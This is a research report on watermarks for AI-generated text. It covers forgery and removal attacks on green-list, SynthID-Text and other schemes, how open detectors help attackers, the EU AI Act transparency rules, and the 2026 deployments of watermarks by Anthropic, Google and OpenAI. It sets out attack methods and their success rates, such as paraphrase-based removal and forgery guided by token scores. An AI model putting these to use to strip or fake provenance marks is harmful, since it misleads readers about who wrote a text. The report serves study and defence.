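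The other forger used the method of Jovanović and colleagues with 30,000 marked texts, the same number they had collected in 2024. The detector accepted at most 1% of the forged texts. An and colleagues had also obtained weak results with this method, between 4% and 28%. But Shen, Huang and Wan reached 98% with it against one version of the green list in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025).

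This is partly because Jovanović and colleagues tailored some features of their method to SelfHash. Zhang and colleagues found that one of these features made forgery less effective against other watermarks. They did not test SelfHash because it took more than 300 seconds to write 200 tokens, compared with less than 10 seconds for a simpler green list. The best-known forgery result therefore concerns a version that a provider would be unlikely to use.

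This cannot be the whole explanation, because Jovanović and colleagues also forged four other versions of the green list, with success rates from 54% to 97%. The watermark that Li and colleagues tested was fairly weak, and their detector recognised only 64% to 75% of the genuine marked text in the runs with this forger. A weak mark leaves fewer traces to learn from. Whatever the cause, a single success rate is poor evidence of how easily someone could forge a watermark with different settings.

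### The trade-off over context length

The context length is the number of preceding tokens that the software combines with the key. A short context gives an attacker more repeated examples to learn from, but a long one makes the watermark easier to damage by editing the text.

Shen and colleagues measured how context length affects the forging and removal of green-list watermarks. They gave the forger 30,000 marked answers and set the detector to a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector accepted 98% of the forgeries when the context was three tokens long, 85% at four, 31% at five and 13% at six. To test removal, they had ChatGPT paraphrase marked news text. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector recognised 83% of the paraphrased texts with a context of three tokens and 53% with six.

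Carmona, Irureta and colleagues assumed in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (November 2026) that an attacker reads the published design and chooses whichever attack it resists less well. They tested nine schemes on OPT-1.3B and Mistral 7B. The table gives results for five, including the researchers' own, KeyedLex. The forgery column shows the result for the most successful of up to three forgers, against a detector with a 5% false-positive rate. The last column shows how much of the detector's ability to distinguish marked from ordinary text was lost after the most damaging edit.

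| Scheme | What the software combines with the key | Forgeries accepted | Detection ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing, so the green list never changes | 100% | 15–18% |
| Green list, short context | The previous token | 90–94% | 37–41% |
| Green list, long context | Several previous tokens | 5–7% | 80–93% |
| SynthID-Text | Several previous tokens | 6–9% | 66–68% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33–56% | 53–60% |

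SynthID-Text resisted forgery almost completely. The detector accepted forged texts at close to the rate for ordinary texts, which is about 5%. This agrees with the low rates that Zhang and colleagues found, but not with DITTO's 80%. Carmona and colleagues also tried a forger trained on 10,000 marked texts, and it succeeded at most 9% of the time.

DITTO's forger had several advantages that may explain the gap. It amplified what the trained model had learned, it came from the same family of models as its target, and An and colleagues tested it on the kind of task it had trained on. Its failure with book reports suggests that such a forger may learn the watermark only for phrases common in one type of text. SynthID-Text therefore seems hard to forge in general, though perhaps not for an attacker who needs to forge only one kind of text.

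Jovanović and colleagues dispute that a provider can trade some protection against forgery for a watermark that survives editing. In their tests, the short-context watermarks that best withstood ordinary paraphrasing lost this strength once the attacker had learned the pattern. DIPPER alone removed the fixed-list Unigram watermark from at most 11% of long texts, but it removed the watermark from 66% to 94% when the attacker's estimates of the pattern guided it.

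### Removal by rewriting alone

Most people who want to remove a watermark will never study it, and can simply ask another AI model to rewrite the text.

Li and colleagues compared this approach with four other ways of removing a watermark. Their experiments covered six schemes, three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 26,096 edited texts. They counted a removal as fully successful only if the text also passed the automatic quality check. On prompts from a collection of web text, simple rewriting by a language model had the highest average success against every scheme.

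In tests of two of the models with SynthID-Text, the detector recognised 192 of 200 passages before editing. Rewriting removed the mark from 178 of them, and 170 of the new versions passed the quality check. A more elaborate method that used the marked model's token scores removed it from 186 of 191 passages, but only 49 of the results were good enough.

Knowing about the watermark did little to help remove it in these tests. Li and colleagues ran five removal methods that first steal information about a green list, and compared each with the best general rewriting method in four settings. The strongest, B4, succeeded with 60% to 83% of the texts, while general rewriting succeeded with 59% to 80%. B4 was ahead in two settings and slightly behind in the other two. The other four methods did worse than general rewriting in every setting.

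These results seem to contradict the large gain that Jovanović and colleagues found in 2024. Text length probably explains the difference. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately chose long texts, since plain paraphrasing already worked reasonably well on texts of fewer than 400 tokens. The language model in Li and colleagues' tests wrote no more than 256 tokens. A long text can still contain enough evidence for the detector to find the mark after an ordinary rewrite, so an attacker gains more from knowing which words to avoid.

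Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with SynthID-Text. After DIPPER alone had rewritten the texts, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate recognised only 7% to 19% of them. Using stolen information as well reduced this to between 1% and 4%, but DIPPER alone had already removed most of the marks. Keeping the scheme secret therefore does little to prevent removal from a short text.

### Defences, and attackers who know them

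A provider might hope to confuse a forger by using several keys. Jovanović and colleagues tried this and found that forgery still succeeded.

Shen and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off with a scheme called SEEK. Its six-token context makes copying harder, but several of the six tokens can independently point the detector to the right list, so an edit that changes one may leave another intact. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector accepted 7% to 18% of the forgeries. At a 1% false-positive rate, it still recognised 81% of marked news texts after ChatGPT had paraphrased them, compared with 53% for an ordinary green list with the same context length. Text quality was about the same. A heavier rewrite with DIPPER reduced detection to 37%.

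The two forging methods in these tests are older than SEEK, and neither exploits its structure. With default settings, SEEK can produce only 64 different green lists, so an attacker who knew how the software chooses among them might need far fewer examples than the six-token context suggests. The low forgery rates are therefore weaker evidence that SEEK resists forgery than they would be if the attacks had been designed for it.

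KeyedLex, the scheme by Carmona and colleagues, has faced attacks of that kind. It has four secret green lists and chooses one for each sentence according to the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in the previous sentence. Paraphrasing changes this mix less than it changes the words. The detector also checks every sentence against all four lists, so it can often find the right one even if an edit has changed the previous sentence.

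On OPT-1.3B, a forger who knew the general design but had to guess how it groups sentences fooled the detector 30% of the time. Knowing the exact grouping raised this to 33%, so disclosing the scheme helped forgers very little, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. Even a forger with the secret lists succeeded only 56% of the time. But these rates are well above the detector's 5% false-positive rate, and on Mistral 7B a forger trained on marked text reached 56% without the lists.

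Editors who knew the design did more damage. KeyedLex needs to find the boundaries between sentences, so deleting all the punctuation roughly halved the detector's ability to recognise the mark. Reading the text in blocks of 20 tokens almost eliminated this weakness but raised the forgery rate from 30% to 54%. The scheme also recognised only 88% of unedited marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, while SynthID-Text recognised all of them. KeyedLex is a compromise that avoids the worst results for both forgery and removal, but nobody has yet shown a scheme that resists both well.

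### From small models to deployed ones

The researchers in these experiments watermarked open models, nearly all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and usually tested English texts of a few hundred tokens. None of them attacked a watermark in a commercial service. When An and colleagues used DITTO to imitate larger models from other developers, with 14 and 20 billion parameters, the detector accepted only 35% to 42% of the forgeries. A leading commercial model may be even harder to imitate, but no one has measured this.

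The settings also differ in ways that outsiders cannot check. Carmona and colleagues used SynthID-Text as Google released it, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI deploy are not public. Carmona's group, Li and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all took their SynthID-Text code from the same open toolkit, MarkLLM. All three groups found that rewriting removes much of this watermark, but a flaw or an unusual default in the toolkit could affect all their results.

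Detection also depends on the type of text. Before any attempt at removal, Li and colleagues' detector recognised SynthID-Text in 192 of 200 passages based on web text, but in only 113 of 200 answers to Dolly's prompts. A provider whose users mostly ask short questions could miss many watermarks even if nobody tries to remove them.

The costs are also estimates. The researchers could query their own models as often as they liked, while a provider can limit or close an account. But an attacker needs few answers compared with the number a service with millions of users generates. A group with several accounts could collect 10,000 answers without sending an unusual number of requests from any one account.

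## What experiments and EU rules show about opening the detector

A text watermark that only the provider can detect is of little use to a teacher or a newspaper reader. But an open detector also helps attackers, who can change a text and test it again, as people did with copiers and Photoshop. Most providers have kept their detectors closed for this reason. In October 2026, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues) gave the first measurements of how much an open detector helps an attacker. By then, EU law required providers to make AI-generated text detectable.

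### How much a detector's answers help an attacker

Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, watermarked 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The answers averaged about 360 tokens. For the forgery tests, they tried to add the watermark to human-written answers, which averaged 220 tokens. They set the detector to a 0.1% false-positive rate.

The study considered four levels of access to the detector. An attacker might have no detector, or one that gives only a yes-or-no verdict. A more open detector might report a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high by chance. The most open would reveal the score of every token.

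The attacker either had a smaller language model rephrase the whole text or replaced a tenth of its words with alternatives that another model suggested. With a yes-or-no detector, the attacker could only make changes blindly and stop once the detector no longer found the watermark. Token scores let the attacker choose each word for its effect on the result. The table gives the success rates against single-key versions of Aaronson's scheme and the green list.

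| Attack | Watermark | No detector | Yes-or-no verdict | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Aaronson's scheme | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Green list | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Removal by replacing words | Aaronson's scheme | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by replacing words | Green list | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Aaronson's scheme | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
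| Forgery by rephrasing | Green list | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by replacing words | Aaronson's scheme | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by replacing words | Green list | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Token scores are unsafe to publish because they make forgery practical for people who have never studied the watermark. A yes-or-no verdict gives a forger almost no useful information. The forger can keep submitting texts until the detector flags one by chance, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate this takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

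The verdict helps more with removal. Across the four watermarks that Milis and colleagues tested, it raised the success rate of rephrasing by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the attacker also changed the texts slightly less. But rephrasing already worked well without a detector. Gemma 3 4B, a model from another developer, removed the watermark from 99.1% of the answers it rephrased. An open detector therefore matters most to someone who wants to keep nearly all of the original wording.

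Milis and colleagues treat revealing a p-value as almost as dangerous as revealing a list of token scores, though a p-value appears to disclose much less. An attacker can submit a text with and without a particular word and infer the word's score from the change in the p-value. The paper argues that this works but gives no separate success rates. The attack takes at least twice as many queries as one that uses token scores, and a rounded p-value would presumably reveal less than an exact one.

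### Publishing one key and keeping another

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider watermarks text with two keys and publishes a detector for only one of them. For each token, the software picks one of the two keys with equal probability. The provider keeps private the other key and a full detector that combines the scores from both.

The public detector is weaker because it has only half of the evidence. It missed 9.0% of the unedited watermarked answers, while the full detector missed 1.7%. When both had only the first 100 tokens of each answer, the public detector recognised 24.6% and the full detector 57.7%.

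The second key also lets the provider check for tampering. In an untouched text, the two keys should produce similar scores, because each influenced about half of the tokens. An attacker who uses the public detector as a guide changes mainly the public score. A public score much higher than the other therefore suggests forgery, and a much lower one suggests removal.

To test whether the public and private scores differ by more than chance, the provider subtracts the private score from the public score at each token and adds up the differences. It then repeats the sum 50,000 times, each time reversing the signs of a random selection of the differences. If at most about one in 1,000 of these random totals is as extreme as the real one, the provider flags the text. Either the watermark test or the tampering test can wrongly flag ordinary unmarked text, so the combined false-alarm rate is about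 0.2%.

The next table shows how this worked against a forger who had the public key's token scores and replaced words in human-written answers.

| Words replaced | Fooled the public detector | Fooled the full detector | Fooled it and escaped the tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |

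Cautious forgeries fail the full detector's test, and aggressive ones leave the two scores far apart. Attempts to remove the watermark followed a similar pattern. When attackers replaced 10% of the words, using token scores raised their success rate against both tests from 6.7% to 32.4%. When they replaced 20%, using the scores lowered it from 26.9% to 2.9%.

Attackers who knew about the tampering test did better. The most successful forger stopped only once the public p-value was 100 times smaller than needed. This got past the public detector 99.9% of the time, and 44.7% of the forgeries also passed both of the provider's tests. That is a high rate for a defence that Milis and colleagues say keeps forgery mostly detectable.

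The design works better when the public detector gives only a verdict. In one test, the attacker could replace up to 20% of the words and stopped as soon as the public detector no longer found the watermark. This fooled the public detector for 72.6% of the texts, but the full detector missed only 4.6% of them. An attacker who ignored the public detector and replaced the full 20% would have escaped the full detector 26.9% of the time. Attackers who trust the public verdict may therefore stop too early.

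Only the provider can run the tampering test. If a forged text fools the public detector, a reader can't tell that the provider's second, private key would expose it. Anyone harmed by the forgery has to ask the provider, which may have an interest in denying that its model wrote the text. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to social media platforms, regulators and plagiarism services. This would let more people check texts, but it would also spread the private key or access to it.

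Paraphrasing without access to a detector weakens both scores equally, so it does not trigger the tampering test. Milis and colleagues tried to fix this by making the public key depend on more of the preceding tokens than the private key does, so that any edit would damage the public score more. But this weakened the full detector more than it improved the tampering test.

The main results were similar with two other small open models. Across 17 languages, between 4% and 36% of forgeries survived both tests when the forger replaced 20% of the words, although each language had fewer than 75 texts. Milis and colleagues also built two-key versions of the green list and SynthID-Text. They attacked only their own implementations, so the figures may not apply to a commercial service.

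### Article 50(2) and the Commission's study

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty does not cover AI that only helps with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. The article does not specify who should be able to detect the mark.

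The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An amendment, the AI Omnibus, extended the deadline to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission paid for an independent study of whether text markings could meet these requirements. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), by Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, compares five approaches: watermarks, signals built into a model's parameters, digitally signed metadata, a provider's records of its output, and software that recognises AI writing without needing a mark.

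None of the approaches met every requirement. Puccetti found that robust marks can be forged, because someone can change what a text says without destroying the mark. Marks that nobody can forge, such as a digital signature attached to a PDF, are easy to remove. The signature reveals any change to the document, but it disappears when someone copies the text into an email. Combining a signature with a robust watermark does not solve the problem, because an attacker can discard the signature and edit the watermarked text.

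The forgery Puccetti describes here is piggyback spoofing, which can be done without knowing the key. Longer contexts and split keys, which make it harder to watermark new text, therefore do little to prevent it. Milis and colleagues' tampering test would probably miss such a change too, because a few edits made without a detector affect both scores about equally.

The study's five-point ratings of each approach are Puccetti's own judgements, so they show which trade-offs exist more reliably than how large they are. Puccetti also gives experiments more weight than theory, partly because of a 2025 test by Harel-Canada and colleagues. In that test, watermarks withstood the random-rewriting attack that Zhang and colleagues had used to prove strong watermarks impossible. The result does not make ordinary rewriting any less effective at removing watermarks.

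### What the Code of Practice asks of providers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) turns the article's general requirements into specific commitments. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026, and in July the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains that signing is voluntary, but that providers that do not sign must justify their own measures to the authorities. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) announced that Meta had decided to sign.

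Under the Code, most content needs two kinds of mark, signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer or the words on a website, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text of fewer than 200 tokens is exempt because current watermarks are often too unreliable at that length. The Code's drafters expect to lower the threshold as methods improve.

Signatories must offer free detection. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of requests, if the service is costly to run. If the general public may see the AI-generated content, the public must normally be able to use the detector.

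The rule is different for free-form text. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories "may" restrict access to this kind of detection, and the Code defines "may" as marking an option. A provider can therefore open its text detector to everyone. Some summaries describe the rule inaccurately. The law firm PLMJ, for example, writes that access "will be restricted to specialists".

A provider that restricts access must still admit verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, universities and civil society organisations. The restriction may last only until more reliable detectors become standard. The Code's stated reason for allowing it is that text detectors are less reliable and robust and may give misleading results. The Code does not list the risk that a detector's answers help attackers as a separate reason, so a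 provider with a very dependable detector might find it harder to justify restricting access.

Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard way to send a text to the right detector, join a shared detection service or offer something comparable. Another option is a signpost, an openly readable mark that indicates which provider's detector to use. Anyone could copy a signpost, as anyone can copy the EURion circles, but the copy would only direct a reader to a detector, which would still need to find the secret watermark.

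Puccetti proposes that a trusted authority run a central service that forwards each text to every participating provider, so providers would not have to give the authority their keys. But if 20 detectors each had an independent false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 2% of human-written texts would trigger at least one of them. To avoid this, the service would need stricter detectors, which would miss more short watermarked texts.

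Another rule in the Code could prolong the damage from a leaked key. A signatory may replace its detector only if the new one still recognises content marked earlier, with no exception for a compromised key. The new detector would therefore have to keep accepting forgeries made with the old key.

### Verdicts, query limits and restricted access

Google has considered the same conflict for images. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark that Google had put in more than ten billion images and video frames. At the time, only trusted testers could use the verification service. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make important attacks difficult and expensive, for instance by limiting how many queries the detector accepts per second.

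That reasoning applies to text too, but the risks may differ. SynthID-Image uses one neural network to add its mark to a finished image and another to detect it. An attacker can search for pixel changes that are too small to notice but cause the detector to make mistakes. Attackers have fewer such options with text, because replacing a word is visible and may change the meaning, but they can easily rephrase a whole text.

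Query limits would help most with a detector that reports p-values, because an attacker who tested 50 possible words at each of 300 positions would need at least 15,000 queries for one text. The limits would do little against an attacker who paraphrases the text and uses the detector's yes-or-no verdicts as a guide. In Milis and colleagues' version of this attack, the attacker makes the paraphrase more random in steps and needs only about five queries.

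The European Commission's Code encourages rate limits but makes them harder to apply. A provider may release its detector as software, and nobody can count the queries people run on their own computers. If it offers an online service instead, it must give the expert groups unlimited free access. It must also delete submitted texts immediately after checking them, although it may briefly keep minimal traffic data to prevent abuse. Without the texts, it is hard to notice when someone submits one edited version after another.

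Restricting the detector to experts reduces the number of potential attackers but leaves most readers unable to check a text. It also depends on every school, newspaper and charity with access keeping its account secure. People without access may still learn the detector's verdicts indirectly. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check most of the content shared online. If a platform labels watermarked posts, any user can post a draft and see whether the label appears.

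A yes-or-no verdict is the most promising of these measures because it gives the public an answer while keeping forgers' success rate close to chance. Providers would have to leave out details that seem useful. Puccetti suggests that an interface could report a confidence level, and the Code lets signatories show which parts of a text are AI-generated. For a text watermark, precise confidence levels or locations would give attackers some of the information that made forgery practical in the experiments.

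Even a yes-or-no detector would be more useful for confirming that a model wrote a text than for ruling it out. Rewriting removes most watermarks, so a negative result is weak evidence of who wrote the text. A positive result is stronger evidence that the provider's model produced much of the wording, as long as the key is still secret. However, someone may have changed an important word afterward.

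## What has happened to text watermarks in public use

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, Anthropic began watermarking Claude's in August 2026, and OpenAI announced a text watermark that October. Outsiders have had to study these watermarks without the keys and, in most cases, without a detector, so they have only indirect evidence of how the watermarks perform.

### How Anthropic disclosed Claude's watermark

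Press coverage of Anthropic's help article began on 11 August 2026. *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the watermark would apply worldwide to Claude models launched from 2 August and could survive copying and some editing. Anthropic had not yet published any detection tools, as Southern (2026) noted in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that a press office's human-written draft could carry an AI signature even if Claude had only tidied or translated it.

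When Anthropic identified the scheme on 14 August, it also responded to this concern. A text that Claude has only proofread may carry too little of the watermark to detect, while a translation by Claude carries it throughout. The company said it was marking text worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. It wrote that "future" Claude models would carry the watermark and that it would soon offer a detection service.

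The first such model, Claude Fable 5.1, arrived two weeks later, on 28 August. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that in September it was the only model in Anthropic's catalogue from after 2 August. Anthropic planned to add the watermark to its older models by the EU's deadline of 2 December. On 23 September its support page listed no text watermark for two of them, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, but by 8 November it listed one for both.

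By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, all with text watermarks. Claude's text also carries the watermark when customers use it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six older models, Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

Anthropic has opened the detector only to selected users. It announced a private preview in an update on 1 September, and the preview was still running in early December. The expert groups named in the EU's Code of Practice can apply, as can some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. The table compares what Anthropic has disclosed with what it has kept private.

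| Subject | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The models, products and regions | When marking began on each older model, and when the software skips a word |
| Scheme | A version of SynthID-Text that uses "a few words that come before" | The exact context length, the strength of the watermark and the treatment of repeated phrases |
| Key | That it contains no information about users | The key itself, the number of keys and how often they change |
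| Detector | Who may apply to use it | Its error rates and the score at which it flags a text |

Not knowing the context length is a modest obstacle to an attacker. The adaptive method of Zhang and colleagues works without it, but it had little success against SynthID-Text in the laboratory.

### Removal tools that nobody could test

Developers released tools for removing the watermark within days of the announcement. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the most popular one had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 19 August. Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, built its first version in about five hours. US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week.

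Meyer's tool deletes hidden characters and metadata, then rewrites the text. Deleting hidden characters does not affect Claude's watermark, which uses none, but people had some reason to suspect hidden characters. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that in 2025 users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI explained as a by-product of training.

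The rewriting step is more likely to work, because simple rewriting removed SynthID-Text from most short passages in laboratory tests. But Meyer does not guarantee that his tool removes the watermark, and his users could not check, because nobody outside Anthropic had a detector in August.

The developers of these tools probably did not have watermarked Claude text to practise on. Stanciuc writes that Anthropic began marking Claude's output on 2 August, but Anthropic said that only models launched from that date would carry the watermark at first. Fable 5.1 came out more than a week after Meyer's tool passed 14,000 stars. Developers could have tested their tools on an open model with Google's published code. Nemecek and colleagues report that nobody had published evidence that the popular remover worked, and its stars only count the people who bookmarked it.

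Meyer told Business Insider that he supports attributing content but objects to a mark that treats authorship as all or nothing. Anthropic concedes that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

### Does secrecy cause distrust?

Nemecek and colleagues gathered the main objections to Claude's watermark from press coverage and online discussions. Users said it would damage Claude's writing, especially its code, and that it secretly identified them. In the same threads, some said that anyone could remove it and others that nobody could. The business press reported that some subscribers had cancelled. Anthropic replied that the watermark had no practical effect on quality and could not be traced to a person.

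Neither side could prove its case, which Nemecek and colleagues see as the real failure. They argue that it is rational for people to assume the worst when they cannot check a company's assurances.

Anyone can inspect Claude's text for hidden characters or count the tokens in an answer, and Anthropic's account has held up on both points. But outsiders would need answers from the same Claude model with and without the watermark to measure its effect on quality, and only Anthropic can supply those.

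The claim that the watermark does not identify users is the hardest to check. SynthID-Text puts no information about the user into the text, but a provider could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding the key that matches it. Ruling this out would require an independent auditor with access to the company's key management, because no outside test can do it, and no such auditor exists.

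Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaints about quality using Google's published scheme on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another model compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 500 open-ended prompts and judged most pairs to be ties. The watermarked answers had an overall win rate of 50.1% for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, where 50% means no preference.

The models also wrote programs for 364 problems. The watermark left the share of Gemma's programs that worked practically unchanged, at 61.8% compared with 61.4% without it, but lowered Llama's share from 63.8% to 60.7%.

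The watermark was much harder to detect in code than in prose. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector recognised 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones, but on code it did barely better than chance. The programs were short and left the models little choice, and more than a quarter of them were identical with and without the watermark. Google also provides a trained detector, which may do better than the simple averaging that Nemecek and colleagues used. Even so, their results suggest that unidentifiable AI-generated code is a bigger concern for regulators than damaged code is for programmers.

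The explanation for the distrust is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nemecek and colleagues did not survey users and make no claim about how common each objection was. They also note that Google had used the same kind of watermark for two years with far less public attention. Outsiders could not verify Google's assurances either, so lack of verification cannot be the only reason Claude's users reacted so strongly.

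Nemecek and colleagues ask providers to release matched answers with and without the watermark, a detector that reports scores, and the settings they use. They also call for accredited audits, a shared way to test watermarks, and a common interface to all providers' detectors. But Milis and colleagues later found that detailed scores help attackers, so a provider might have to limit such a detector to accredited testers.

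They argue that publishing the settings would not make removal easier, because someone who paraphrases a text does not use the settings. This seems right, but it does not address forgery, since someone trying to steal the watermark would benefit from knowing the context length.

### An outside test for Claude's watermark

In an audit, Desyatirikov examined whether someone without the key can tell that Claude's text has a watermark. Such a test could show whether a provider applies the watermark it has announced, and could also help an attacker decide whether a model's output is worth collecting. Desyatirikov did not try to recover keys or to forge or remove the watermark.

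It began with a test that other researchers had published. The model has to complete a sentence such as "I ate 3333" with a random word from a list of four fruits. SynthID-Text combines the key with the last few tokens, so it should keep favouring the same fruits after the same digits. The tester samples each of the 90 combinations of nine digits and ten openings ("I ate", "I chose" and so on) several times. If the model has a watermark, its preference should change with the digit in the same way for every opening.

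In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried ten versions of this test on Fable 5.1 and found no sign of a watermark. One version was uninformative because Fable chose pears in 612 of 628 answers. With a similar number of answers, the same test easily detected SynthID-Text in a small open model.

A small change to the software could explain the difference. SynthID-Text does not mark a word when the tokens before it have already occurred in the same answer. Google's published code checks only the answer for repetitions, but a provider could make it check the user's prompt as well. The test asks the model to copy digits from the prompt, so the changed software would treat them as a repetition and leave the next word unmarked. When Desyatirikov made this change to the open model, the test no longer found the watermark, although it was still active elsewhere in the text. Nobody outside Anthropic knows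 whether Claude's software works this way.

Two attempts to repair the test failed. One described the number in words, such as "twelve copies of the digit 3", but naming a digit made even an unwatermarked open model prefer certain fruits. The other compared two lines within one answer and gave a positive result for Fable, but also for Haiku 4.5, which had no watermark at the time.

In the final version, the model is given a 40-digit number with a space after every digit and asked to write it without spaces, so it has to produce a token sequence that is not in the prompt. The nine versions of the number differ only in the last digit. The model then chooses between plums, limes, dates and kiwis.

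Fable's choice depended strongly on that digit. It chose kiwis in 68% to 72% of its answers when the number ended in 1 or 2, but in only 19% to 24% when it ended in 3, 5 or 6. Desyatirikov measured the gap between the digits with the highest and lowest average share of kiwis, after correcting for differences between the openings. The gap was 57 percentage points for Fable, compared with 12 for Sonnet 5 and 7 for Haiku 4.5, neither of which Anthropic had marked yet.

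The result was still inconclusive under the rules that Desyatirikov had set before collecting the answers. One rule was that refusals must not cluster on particular digits. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. A safety filter that blocked some answers more than others could have created the pattern. Combinations with few refusals showed nearly the same shift, 0.55, which makes this explanation less likely.

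The size of the shift doesn't prove that there is a watermark either. Desyatirikov later ran the final test on another open model without a watermark, and its choices shifted by 0.59. Some models are more likely to produce certain words after certain digits.

Better evidence came when Anthropic added the watermark to its older models. On 8 November, Desyatirikov repeated the test on Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 with the same prompts, and also tested two newer models that had carried the watermark since release. None of the four refused any requests. The last column shows how closely each model's preferences across the nine digits matched Fable's, where 1 is a perfect match.

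| Model | Month | Watermarked, according to Anthropic | Shift | Correlation with Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 | 0.89 |

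Sonnet 5's shift rose from 0.12 to 0.47 after Anthropic marked the model, and its pattern of choices came to resemble Fable's. A natural tendency to favor kiwis after certain digits would not explain why the change appeared between September and November. Anthropic may have changed something else about the model in those weeks, but a different change would be unlikely to reproduce Fable's pattern. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation. Sonnet 5's result was again formally inconclusive because it fell just short of the planned level of statistical confidence.

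The result for Haiku 4.5 remains unexplained. Anthropic lists the model as watermarked, but the test found no shift under its planned rules. Anthropic's warning about changed settings does not explain this, because Desyatirikov used the default ones. The model copied the 40-digit number correctly in only 46% of its answers, which could have obscured a pattern. The test can also miss a weak watermark however many answers it uses. On the open model, it detected the weakest version in only 13% of trials, even with 1,000 answers for each combination.

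If the watermark does cause the shift, the similar patterns suggest that several Claude models share the same keys and that those keys did not change between September and November, neither of which Anthropic has disclosed. If so, an attacker could collect examples from whichever model was cheapest and combine them, and a leaked key would affect all of these models. The audit did not compare answers given to different customers, so it does not show whether their keys differ.

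The test also took much more effort than reading about a banknote mark such as the EURion circles, which Kuhn described on a single page. The main September run on Fable alone took 8,840 requests, and it revealed neither the key nor a way to forge the watermark. Outsiders will find it hard to repeat the comparison of Sonnet 5 before and after it was watermarked, because all the models on Anthropic's list now have the watermark.

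### Google, OpenAI and other providers

Google has used SynthID-Text for longer than any other company. Its researchers compared watermarked and ordinary answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings, though Google published only the overall results. Hugging Face announced in *Introducing SynthID Text* that the code Google released in 2024 had become part of an open software library. Google was still using the scheme in Gemini in November 2026, so publishing the method did not lead the company to abandon it.

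OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company worried that people could easily remove the watermark and that even a low false-positive rate would wrongly flag a great deal of text at OpenAI's scale. It also expected detection to affect non-native speakers most, because they rely more on AI to help them write.

OpenAI changed its position because of the EU's rules. On 5 October 2026, it announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would introduce text watermarks in phases, and described the technology as early and significantly limited. According to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026), OpenAI planned to apply the scheme, called textGrain, to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and to let developers anywhere switch it on. So OpenAI limits its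 watermark by region, which Anthropic said it could not yet do reliably.

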